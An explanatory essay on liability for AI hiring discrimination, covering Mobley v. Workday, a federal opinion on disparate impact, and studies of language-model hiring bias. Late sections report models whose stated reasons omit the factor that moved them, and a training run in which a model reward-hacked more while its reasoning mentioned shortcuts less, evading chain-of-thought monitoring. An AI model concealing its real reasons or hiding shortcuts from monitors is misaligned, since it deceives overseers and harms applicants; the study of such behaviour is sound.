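Companies often answer complaints about screening software by saying that a human made the final decision. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* reports that the software company Workday defends itself this way, and objects that the human reviewers see a recommendation but not the reasoning behind it.

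Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested how much difference the human makes. They analyzed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each decision, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with equally good work histories. Their names and their student and cultural organizations indicated their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him. Each remaining decision therefore included two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

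Each participant first chose without any advice, then made three more choices with recommendations that were presented as AI advice but that the researchers had set in advance. One set was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The severely biased recommendations always favored both candidates from one group. For the moderately biased ones, the researchers used the rates at which three real language models had preferred white candidates, or reversed those rates. The table gives the results for eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst.

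| Recommendations | How often they favored white candidates | How often participants chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias toward non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted the recommendations a little when the bias was severe and hardly at all when it was moderate. Results for eight low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, were similar. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were swayed by them. For high-status jobs, severe bias in favor of non-white candidates made participants about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make choices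 about 13% less stereotyped, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

These figures probably overstate how much people follow a recommendation when one candidate is clearly better. The four serious candidates were equally qualified, so participants could save effort by following the recommendation without choosing a worse candidate. Most participants also weren't professional recruiters, and nobody would hold them responsible for a bad choice. But four minutes for five résumés is fairly realistic, and many real shortlists include candidates who are hard to separate.

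These results imply that when the advice was biased, race was more likely than not a but-for cause of a non-white candidate's rejection, even though a person made every choice and people showed no such preference when they chose without advice. With the moderate bias toward white candidates, participants left out one of the two non-white candidates 75% of the time, so each of those two had a 37.5% risk of rejection, compared with 12.5% for each white candidate. Trading his name and organizations with a white candidate would have lowered a non-white candidate's risk from 37.5% to 12.5%, a drop of two-thirds, so the chance that a rejected non-white candidate would have been selected after the trade is at least two in three. With the severe bias, it is about 89%.

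A company therefore can't show that its software did not cause a rejection just by pointing to a human reviewer. *Staub* had already held that human judgment does not automatically break the chain of causation, and the experiment suggests that this view is realistic. The company may also be arguing that the reviewer was not biased. The experiment does not contradict that argument and if anything supports it, since the participants treated the groups alike before the software was involved. The plaintiff still has to find someone who meant the software to discriminate.

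A review would count as independent under *Staub* only if the reviewer reached a decision that was justified without the score. The simplest way to do this is to have the manager read the applications and write down a choice, with reasons, before seeing the software's recommendation. Wilson and colleagues did not test that arrangement, and it would use up much of the time that companies buy the software to save.

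## Mobley v. Workday: why the intent claim against screening software failed

Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications, but he could not point to anyone who meant the software to discriminate. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and he has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out his allegations in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley said that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, all without success.

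One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already working as a contractor in a role that allegedly required the same qualifications. He applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Many of the employers made him take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he argued that people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse on these. He alleged that Workday's tools had learned from biased data, reflected the employers' biases, and determined whether an application went any further. Workday denies this. In ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, a spokesperson said that its tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else".

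Mobley claimed that Workday had intentionally discriminated against him because of his race and age. He also brought disparate impact claims based on race, age and disability.

### Whether a vendor can be liable

The federal statutes restrict employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), Mobley had not alleged, among other things, whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both. In his second complaint, he argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

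This argument succeeded in July 2024 because the statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Lin held that a company can become an agent when employers delegate to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The maker of a spreadsheet program is not an agent, even if an employer uses the program to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, recommended some applicants and rejected others. Lin thought it made no difference that software did this instead of a person. She dismissed the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs on his own.

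At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that intentionally supplies a tool it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers would fail unless they knew about the screening. Lin wrote that if the law did not reach the vendor either, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The agency rule closes that gap by making the vendor liable for its own discrimination, whereas in a cat's paw case such as *Staub*, an employer is liable for the bias of its own supervisor.

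The ruling was about what Mobley alleged, and he still has to prove that Workday's tools work as he says. But it settled that if Workday is liable as an employer in its own right, he would need to show intent on the part of the people at Workday.

### Why the impact claim survived

For his impact claims, Mobley had to identify a particular practice, a disparity, and a causal link between them. Workday objected that its tools varied from one employer to the next, so there was no single practice to challenge. Lin found it plausible that the tools had a common component that discriminated, because so many employers in different industries had rejected him. She compared his record to more than 100 qualified applicants like him all applying to one company and being rejected. The rejections in the middle of the night suggested that software had made the decisions. Mobley had also cited the résumé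 tool that Amazon abandoned and research on biased training data.

A record of 100 rejections is weaker evidence than it sounds, because its strength depends on how often employers interview qualified applicants, a figure Lin did not have. If they interview 10%, and each application is independent, the chance of 100 straight rejections is less than 1 in 30,000, which is too low to explain by bad luck. If they interview only 2%, the chance is about 13%, and among millions of applicants a great many would have Mobley's record without any discrimination. The rejections also can't show whether the cause was his race, age, health or something else on his résumé. Lin did not need to resolve these questions, since a complaint only has to make discrimination plausible.

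### Why the intent claim failed

Mobley met two of the requirements for a disparate treatment claim. Judge Lin accepted that he was qualified for the jobs. Workday argued that he had never disclosed his race or age, but she thought the software could plausibly have inferred his race from his Morehouse degree and his age from his 1995 graduation and long work history.

Mobley failed on the remaining question, whether Workday intended its tools to discriminate. He argued that the company was aware of their discriminatory effects. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that awareness is not enough, relying on *Liu v. Uber*, which the Ninth Circuit had decided less than three weeks earlier. The Supreme Court drew the same line in *Feeney* between acting because of a harmful effect and acting in spite of it. Lin dismissed the intent claims without giving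 Mobley another chance to rewrite them.

Lin treated the imaginary vendor's conduct as intentional discrimination, even though that vendor also only "knows" what its tool does. This is consistent with rejecting Mobley's intent claim if it matters what the company knows. The imaginary vendor knows that its tool applies a rule against graduates of historically Black colleges, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason to supply such a tool. Mobley alleged only that Workday knew its tools produced unequal results, which a company might tolerate for many reasons. On this reading, a company that learns its model deducts points for "Morehouse" and keeps the deduction is much closer to the imaginary vendor than one that sees a gap in its pass rates. But the example was a question to a lawyer about who could be liable, and Lin did not rule on how much a vendor must know.

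Lin also did not decide whether a swap test can prove intent. Mobley had no such test to offer, and this part of the order does not mention *Bostock* or its instruction to change one thing at a time. A plaintiff who could show that the same résumé passes with a different college on it would be alleging something more specific than a disparity. It remains unclear whether Lin would have accepted that as evidence of Workday's intent or only of what its software did.

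Workday's public defense focuses on intent. It told HR Dive that its recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That may be accurate, but it doesn't rebut the disparate impact claim, because a model can learn a proxy for race on its own.

Lin allowed Mobley to ask to restore the intent claims if discovery produces evidence that Workday meant to discriminate. The evidence most likely to help him would be Workday's internal design notes, test results and emails about why it kept a particular input. He can request these documents because his impact claims survived. A plaintiff with the same facts but only an intent claim would have lost before discovery.

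### The case since 2024

Age discrimination suits can proceed as a collective, which people must choose to join. In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Four had already joined him, and each said that employers had rejected them for almost all of the hundreds of jobs they had applied for through Workday. Workday objected that the collective might include "hundreds of millions" of people. Lin replied that if so, it was because Mobley had plausibly accused the company of discriminating on that scale. She reasoned that the same evidence could show, for everyone in the collective, whether the system disadvantages older applicants. She was applying a lenient standard, and Workday could ask her to break up the collective after discovery.

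The court discusses two tools in its order. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley alleges that the other, Workday Assessment Connector, can detect that an employer disfavors candidates from a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday says this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features. If Mobley is right, the tool would reproduce the prejudice of an employer's managers even if nobody at Workday shared it. That would strongly support an impact claim but do little to prove that Workday intended to discriminate.

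With the intent claim gone, the age case depends on whether job applicants can bring impact claims under the federal age statute. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that they can't. In March 2026, Lin held that they can, HR Dive reports. Workday had pointed to Congress's failed attempts to amend the statute to cover applicants. It also argued that a 2017 decision from the same district allowing such claims no longer stood, because courts no longer have to defer to federal agencies. Lin replied that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference, and that she found the EEOC's long-standing view persuasive anyway. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. After a final judgment, the Ninth Circuit could still reverse her, which would end the federal age claim.

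The March ruling also dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint did not explain how Workday's tools could discriminate against her. The commentator Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, doubted that screening tools would reveal either condition. The plaintiffs then amended their complaint to explain how, alleging that the tools use gaps in employment, medical leave, and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. On this theory, the warehouse applicant's two-year gap could be a proxy for illness as easily as for childcare.

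On June 22, 2026, Lin let the new health allegations stand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that she was deciding whether the plaintiffs had permission to add them, so the ruling is not evidence that the tools work as alleged. She refused to let one plaintiff add a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had never asked for permission to bring it. In the part of the order with the widest reach, she held that the plaintiffs could bring claims under California's employment discrimination statute, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because they had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She added that Workday can be liable under that statute for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

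The plaintiffs have also asked to represent everyone affected in a class action, which people do not have to opt into. In September, Dayton's BIN 1340 reported the request in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On November 10, Workday opposed it and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The news site Bot Mutiny reported this in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which links to both filings and cites Reuters. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

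Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000, since each employer chooses whether to turn the features on. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This makes Mobley's long run of rejections weaker evidence against the features, because applicants evidently have similar experiences where they are switched off. But it does not show that the features make no difference. People who join such a lawsuit have mostly failed to get jobs, so their accounts will sound alike however their applications were screened. A useful comparison would need success rates by age.

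Workday also says that the data from discovery contains no ages and the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the plaintiffs have a serious problem with the impact claim too. An expert can estimate ages from graduation dates, as Mobley says the software does, but the result would be less certain.

### How other plaintiffs plead intent

The EEOC could allege intent more easily against iTutorGroup because the age limits it described were explicit rules. A fixed limit also produces the same result every time, so two applications gave Wendy Pincus strong evidence that one existed. Mobley applied to many employers, each with its own settings, and did not know of any such rule.

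*Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, the suit over software that allegedly used colleges, employment history and zip codes to screen out Black applicants, falls between the two. The defendant is the employer, so the case doesn't raise the question of whether a vendor is an employer's agent. Mobley made nearly the same allegation about how software infers race, and Lin accepted it as plausible. The allegation helped Mobley show that the software could have detected his race, but it did not suggest why Workday had built the tools as it did.

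Lin's order does not bind other judges. A court that followed her reasoning would expect Harper to add some fact about the people at Sirius XM. He might allege that they kept using zip codes after an employee warned them about the effect on Black applicants and a test found that the codes did not make the software more accurate. He is unlikely to know this before discovery. If his intent claim fails, so does his section 1981 claim, because that statute does not allow disparate impact claims. He would also lose the chance of uncapped damages.

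Some plaintiffs avoid the question of motive. In a separate California lawsuit, also described by HR Dive, the plaintiffs allege that the company Eightfold AI ranked applicants and compiled reports on them without their knowledge or consent. They can prove that without showing why anyone received a low rank.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Early in Mobley's case, the EEOC filed briefs supporting his argument that Workday counted as an employer. The agency had warned companies in 2023 that they could be liable for the disparate impact of AI hiring tools, but it has since removed that warning from its website, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit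 to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Lin approved the age collective about three weeks later.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, set out the legal argument for this policy on June 9, 2026, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion requested by the chair of the EEOC. The Office concluded that the impact provisions are constitutional only if courts treat a disparity as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, a phrase it borrowed from Justice Scalia.

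The Office starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal results. An employer that fears an impact lawsuit has a reason to check its results by race and change its methods until they look better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), for example, the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost an impact case. The Office argues that the government may not pressure employers into racial decisions that the government could not lawfully make itself.

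It then reads Title VII narrowly to avoid that conflict. Its model is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a voting rights provision about discriminatory results imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Applied to hiring, the Office's approach has three parts:

- The employer needs to show only that its practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Ordinary selection methods, such as aptitude tests and background checks, are presumed to be job related.
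- The plaintiff must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, and must allege facts that support this in her complaint.
- She must also prove that an equally effective alternative would cause less disparity.

The third part connects impact to motive, because the Office reasons that an employer probably wanted the disparity if it turned down an alternative that would work just as well and cost no more.

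Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC, so no court has to accept any of this. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) nevertheless predicts that employers will use the Office's arguments in court. The EEOC has continued to act on the new policy. On June 30 it rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), which adds that former leaders of the agency called the opinion a risk to employers. The risk is that a company that stops checking its hiring methods because of the opinion can still lose to a private plaintiff.

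The main legal objection is that the Office of Legal Counsel's reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the employer, writing that Congress had directed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The Office responds that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination in *Griggs*, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the facts, but the Court did not base its decision on it.

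The text of Title VII is also an obstacle to the Office's reading of "necessity", which includes whatever is convenient or helpful. In 1991, after the Supreme Court had left the burden of persuasion with plaintiffs, Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Under the Office's reading, the employer would have very little to demonstrate.

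The constitutional worry has more support. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld impact claims about housing but warned of "serious constitutional questions" if a statistical disparity alone were enough for liability. Existing law lets employers justify a disparity, so it does not have the flaw the Court warned about. But *Callais* suggests that the present Court may be willing to go further, so the Office's argument is a greater threat to plaintiffs than its limited legal force implies.

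If an impact claim serves only to expose a hidden motive, an applicant harmed by a model that learned its bias from old data would often lose, because there was no motive to expose. And if the people who chose the model never looked for a fairer alternative, they have not "refused" one.

An employer could easily meet the Office's test, as the invented company whose employees lived in two areas, North and South, shows. Its managers had rated Black employees lower, so a model trained on the ratings favored applicants from North, where 80% of the white employees lived. If applicants lived in the same pattern as employees and the company interviewed only people from North, it would interview 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. The company could reply that postcodes help predict ratings. Guessing "good" for everyone from North and "not good" for everyone from South is right 56%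 of the time, compared with 50% for a guess that ignores postcodes. By that measure, a model without postcodes is not "equally effective", so the applicant has no acceptable alternative to offer. The bias in the ratings makes the fairer model look less accurate. The applicant would have to persuade the court to reject the ratings as a measure of performance, and the Office's presumption would put her at a disadvantage from the start.

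Like *Staub*, the Office's approach gives companies a reason not to test their software. The Office treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A company that measures its model's pass rates by race and then adjusts the model to narrow the gap therefore creates evidence of intentional discrimination that it could have avoided creating by never measuring the rates.

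The opinion interprets Title VII, so it threatens Mobley's race claim and the sex discrimination claims that other plaintiffs later added. It is less of a threat to the age and disability claims, which arise under different statutes. The constitutional argument is also much weaker for those claims, because the Constitution restricts racial classifications far more strictly than those based on age or disability. The plaintiffs can also bring some claims under California's statute.

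A future plaintiff with only a Title VII claim would be in a worse position than Mobley was in 2024. Judge Lin inferred a disparity and its cause from his rejections, their timing and published research, and did not ask him to identify an alternative. A judge who adopted the Office's view could demand more specific facts about causation at the outset. If the impact claim failed without those facts, the plaintiff would never reach discovery, where she might have found evidence of intent.

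## Hiring experiments: whether language models state what moved them

Derek Mobley had to infer bias from his rejections because he could not run Workday's software himself. Researchers can run a language model repeatedly, changing the name on a résumé to see whether the decision changes, and then read the model's reasons. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models often gave stereotyped answers to test questions about people, and that their chains of thought justified the answers without mentioning the stereotype (described in Veldanda, 2026, *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*). Later researchers ran similar experiments on hiring. They disagree about which groups the models favor, but those who read the models' reasons seldom found any sign of the applicant's race or sex.

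### Comparing the cited factors with the real ones

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, the model chose Candidate A, now a woman, 70% of the time.

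The explanations cited traits or skills about 84% of the time and age about two-thirds of the time, but never sex. The reasons also changed to suit the result. In one explanation, the model preferred the younger woman for her problem-solving skills. In another, after the candidates' sexes were swapped, it preferred the older woman for her greater life and work experience. Each reason sounds sensible alone, but Candidate A won 26% of the trials as a man and 70% as a woman, a difference of 44 percentage points. The average was 48%, so the differences in age, traits and skills roughly canceled out.

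Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. To measure the real effect of each factor in a question, they have a second language model rewrite the question with only that factor changed or removed, then calculate how far the answers shift. Their measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the answers keep the same proportions and grows as the proportions move apart. They then measure how often the tested model's explanations imply that the factor mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measurements, from +1 when the explanations cite the influential factors most to −1 when they cite them least.

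In the nursing example, the effect of the swap is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The table adds invented effects for the other two factors.

| Factor | Effect on the answers | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.42 | 0% |
| Age | 0.05 (invented) | 67% |
| Traits and skills | 0.02 (invented) | 84% |

The correlation is about −0.99, so these explanations would be almost as unfaithful as the measure allows. The researchers also tested GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about social bias and medicine. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and others were misleading about which medical evidence had affected the answer.

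Under this score, leaving a factor out of an explanation counts as suggesting that it did not matter. A court might be more forgiving, since the *Bostock* majority accepted that people routinely leave out causes when they explain themselves. But the nursing explanations also attributed decisions to differences that together had almost no effect. Those explanations are closer to the false reasons that support a finding of pretext.

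### Realistic hiring prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested newer models than GPT-3.5 and came closer to real hiring by using résumés instead of two-sentence descriptions. Karvonen and Marks took about 110 real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names to signal a Black or white, male or female candidate. They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four models that anyone can download. Every prompt asked the model whether to interview the candidate and told it not to discriminate. They averaged the results over four versions of that instruction.

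With a plain prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, a downloadable model. The commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta and asked for a yes or no. The gaps reached 12 points across the main experiments and 15 with particular versions of the anti-bias instruction.

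Whenever a gap appeared, the models favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gaps between women and men were generally smaller. The commercial models still favored the same groups by similar amounts when the researchers removed one possible explanation, the phrases in Meta's description of its culture about welcoming people from all backgrounds.

Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before they answered removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers searched the reasoning for mentions of race or sex, first with keywords and then with GPT-4o, and found none.

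They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had specifically trained to reason. In one setting, it offered interviews to Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés reversed when the signal of race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either trait in these cases. Some of the reversals may have been due to chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, but the overall gap in interview rates was statistically significant.

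The researchers also replaced the names with a proxy for race, a line saying that the candidate belonged to an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The downloadable models favored the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. This supports Mobley's claim that software can infer an applicant's race from a Morehouse degree, but not his claim that the inference hurt him.

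The prompts still lacked the detailed job description that a real screening tool would have. Karvonen and Marks also did not test age or disability, the other two traits in Mobley's case. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when disability-related awards were added to it.

### Which groups the models favor

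Two more studies found that models favor women. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, with names and pronouns that signaled different races and sexes. Eight models rated the women moderately higher than the men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. In GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, and when they replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

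*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test in Japanese. The researchers converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and tested each one under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored the women an average of 0.162 points higher on a 10-point scale. That equals giving about one woman in six an extra point, which would change the outcome only for candidates near the cutoff. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's sex made little difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all the gap.

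Keita and colleagues found the opposite when they asked models to estimate pay. They turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama and DeepSeek, read all 29,808 versions, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert. Every model, in both roles, estimated a higher average salary for the men. The difference ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, or about $590 to $1,690 on a salary of $60,000. Differences by race were less consistent.

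But the versions differed in more than names and pronouns. A man might be "decisive" and a "technical lead", while a woman was "empathetic" and a "people manager". A further test on 300 résumés and four models therefore varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male descriptions raised the salary estimate for all four models in both roles. The man's name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models in the recruiter role, but for only one in the expert role. Where that effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the total gap. Only the effect of the name, title and pronouns corresponds to the *Bostock* test of changing one thing at a time. The rest comes from wording, which might act as a proxy for sex if women really do use words like "empathetic" about themselves more often than men do.

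The models also wrote a short rationale for each candidate. The rationales for women used warmer words and fewer words suggesting drive or assertiveness, mostly because they echoed the descriptions in the résumés. When only the name, title and pronouns differed, the salary estimate often changed significantly but the language of the rationales rarely did, so a person who read only the rationales would probably have missed the effect on pay.

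Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who found that words such as "competitive" in a job advertisement lowered six small models' recommendations for women, also tested race. They wrote 20 pairs of advertisements with the same job title. One version used inclusive language, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style". The second version lowered non-white candidates' scores, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no systematic difference between two sets of scores and 1 means every score in one set is higher than every score in the other. The effect size for "competitive" language and women was 0.31. The prompt stated the candidate's race or sex, so the models did not have to infer it from a name. A follow-up test found that this explicit label was the main cause of the differences.

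| Study | What the model did | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rated applicants for teaching jobs | Women, and generally Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates |
| Karvonen and Marks | Chose whom to interview at companies such as Meta and General Motors | Women and Black candidates |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Scored résumés in Japanese | Women |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salaries | Men |
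| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Rated how well a job suited a candidate | Men, or white candidates, when the advertisement used certain language |

Keita and colleagues describe an experiment in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

The studies use different models, tasks, prompts and signals of identity, so nobody can say with confidence which difference explains the conflicting results. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention one proposed explanation for the results that favor women, which is that developers overcorrect when they train models to avoid the biases in older text. That seems plausible, but these experiments did not test it. It also would not by itself explain why a model that favors women for interviews might estimate lower salaries for them.

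Removing names gave conflicting results too. It nearly eliminated the gap in Japan, but Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns had little effect in Texas. The two studies measured different things. The Japanese résumés were identical apart from the name, so only the name could cause a gap. The Texas study compared real groups of applicants, who may have differed in experience and other details that correlate with race or sex.

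An applicant therefore can't use a published study to prove that a particular employer's model was biased against people like her. If adding a company's name, location and culture description to the prompt can create a gap, she needs a test of the model with the employer's own instructions and job description. An applicant's rights don't depend on the direction of the bias, because Title VII protects members of majority groups on the same terms, as *Ames* confirmed. A white man rejected because of his name by a model that Karvonen and Marks tested would have as good a claim as a Black woman in the reverse case.

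### Reasons for decisions the model did not make

Even when two people receive the same decision, one may get a worse explanation. Veldanda tested this with 80 scenarios, 20 about hiring and the rest about medical care, credit and legal risk. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a name or another signal of the person's identity. Veldanda told five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, what the decision was and asked them to explain it. On average, the two explanations differed by 30 words in length and by about two school grades in reading level.

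Veldanda reports that these differences are highly significant, but the study's test was nearly certain to produce that result. It measured the size of each difference without recording which person got the longer explanation, then tested whether the typical difference was greater than zero. Almost any two texts differ in length. A more useful test would check whether explanations for people from different groups differ more than explanations for two people from the same group. Veldanda examined the direction of the differences separately and found that different groups came off worse in different ways.

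The experiment is more informative about where generated reasons come from. The models had made none of the decisions they explained. Veldanda also asked them to justify the opposite decision in each scenario, and they did so apart from four technical failures. If a company asks a language model to explain a rejection that a manager or a scoring program made, the model will probably produce a plausible explanation and would have produced an equally plausible one for an offer. Such an explanation is like the argument of a lawyer who can argue either side of a case, which courts do not treat as testimony about what happened.

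### How training can change stated reasons

Developers train a language model partly by scoring its outputs and adjusting its parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model may learn to get a high score through a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing what the user wanted. If the developer penalizes chains of thought that mention the shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less, and training rewards both equally.

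In one Google training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning too, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words about them in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

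The penalty was probably responsible, because the mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning. It was a small run, though, and Google did not use it to build any product.

A company that sells hiring software could make the same mistake if its engineers noticed that the model's reasoning sometimes refers to applicants' sex and deliberately penalized those references. The model may then still use sex but no longer mention it. Nobody has shown that this explains the silence in Karvonen and Marks's experiment, and Google's run had nothing to do with race or sex. But a plaintiff should ask in discovery whether the vendor penalized such references. If it did, their absence from the model's reasoning is a very weak defense, and the engineers' records may show that they knew what the model was doing.

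Written reasoning may also leave out more as models improve. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The hiring experiments all used older models. Karvonen and Marks suggest that a chain of thought is more likely to be faithful on a difficult problem, where the model needs the written steps to reach the answer. Screening a résumé is easier, so the model can decide without writing out the steps.

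### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model processes its input in many layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers with access to the activations can look for traces of a protected trait that never appears in the text.

Karvonen and Marks did this with the four downloadable models. Using a separate set of invented examples, they averaged the activations for each group and treated the difference between the averages as the model's internal marker of race or sex. They then set that marker to the midpoint for every applicant. For example, if the average were 1 for white candidates and 3 for Black candidates, the edit would set everyone to 2. This usually reduced the gaps to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. Where the models had not been biased, the overall interview rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on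 a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit also reduced the gap between the two groups of colleges, even though the researchers had found the marker in examples that had nothing to do with colleges. This suggests that the models inferred race from the college and used it, rather than responding only to the college's reputation. This is useful evidence about proxies, because changing "Morehouse" to "Emory" can show that the college matters but can't show why.

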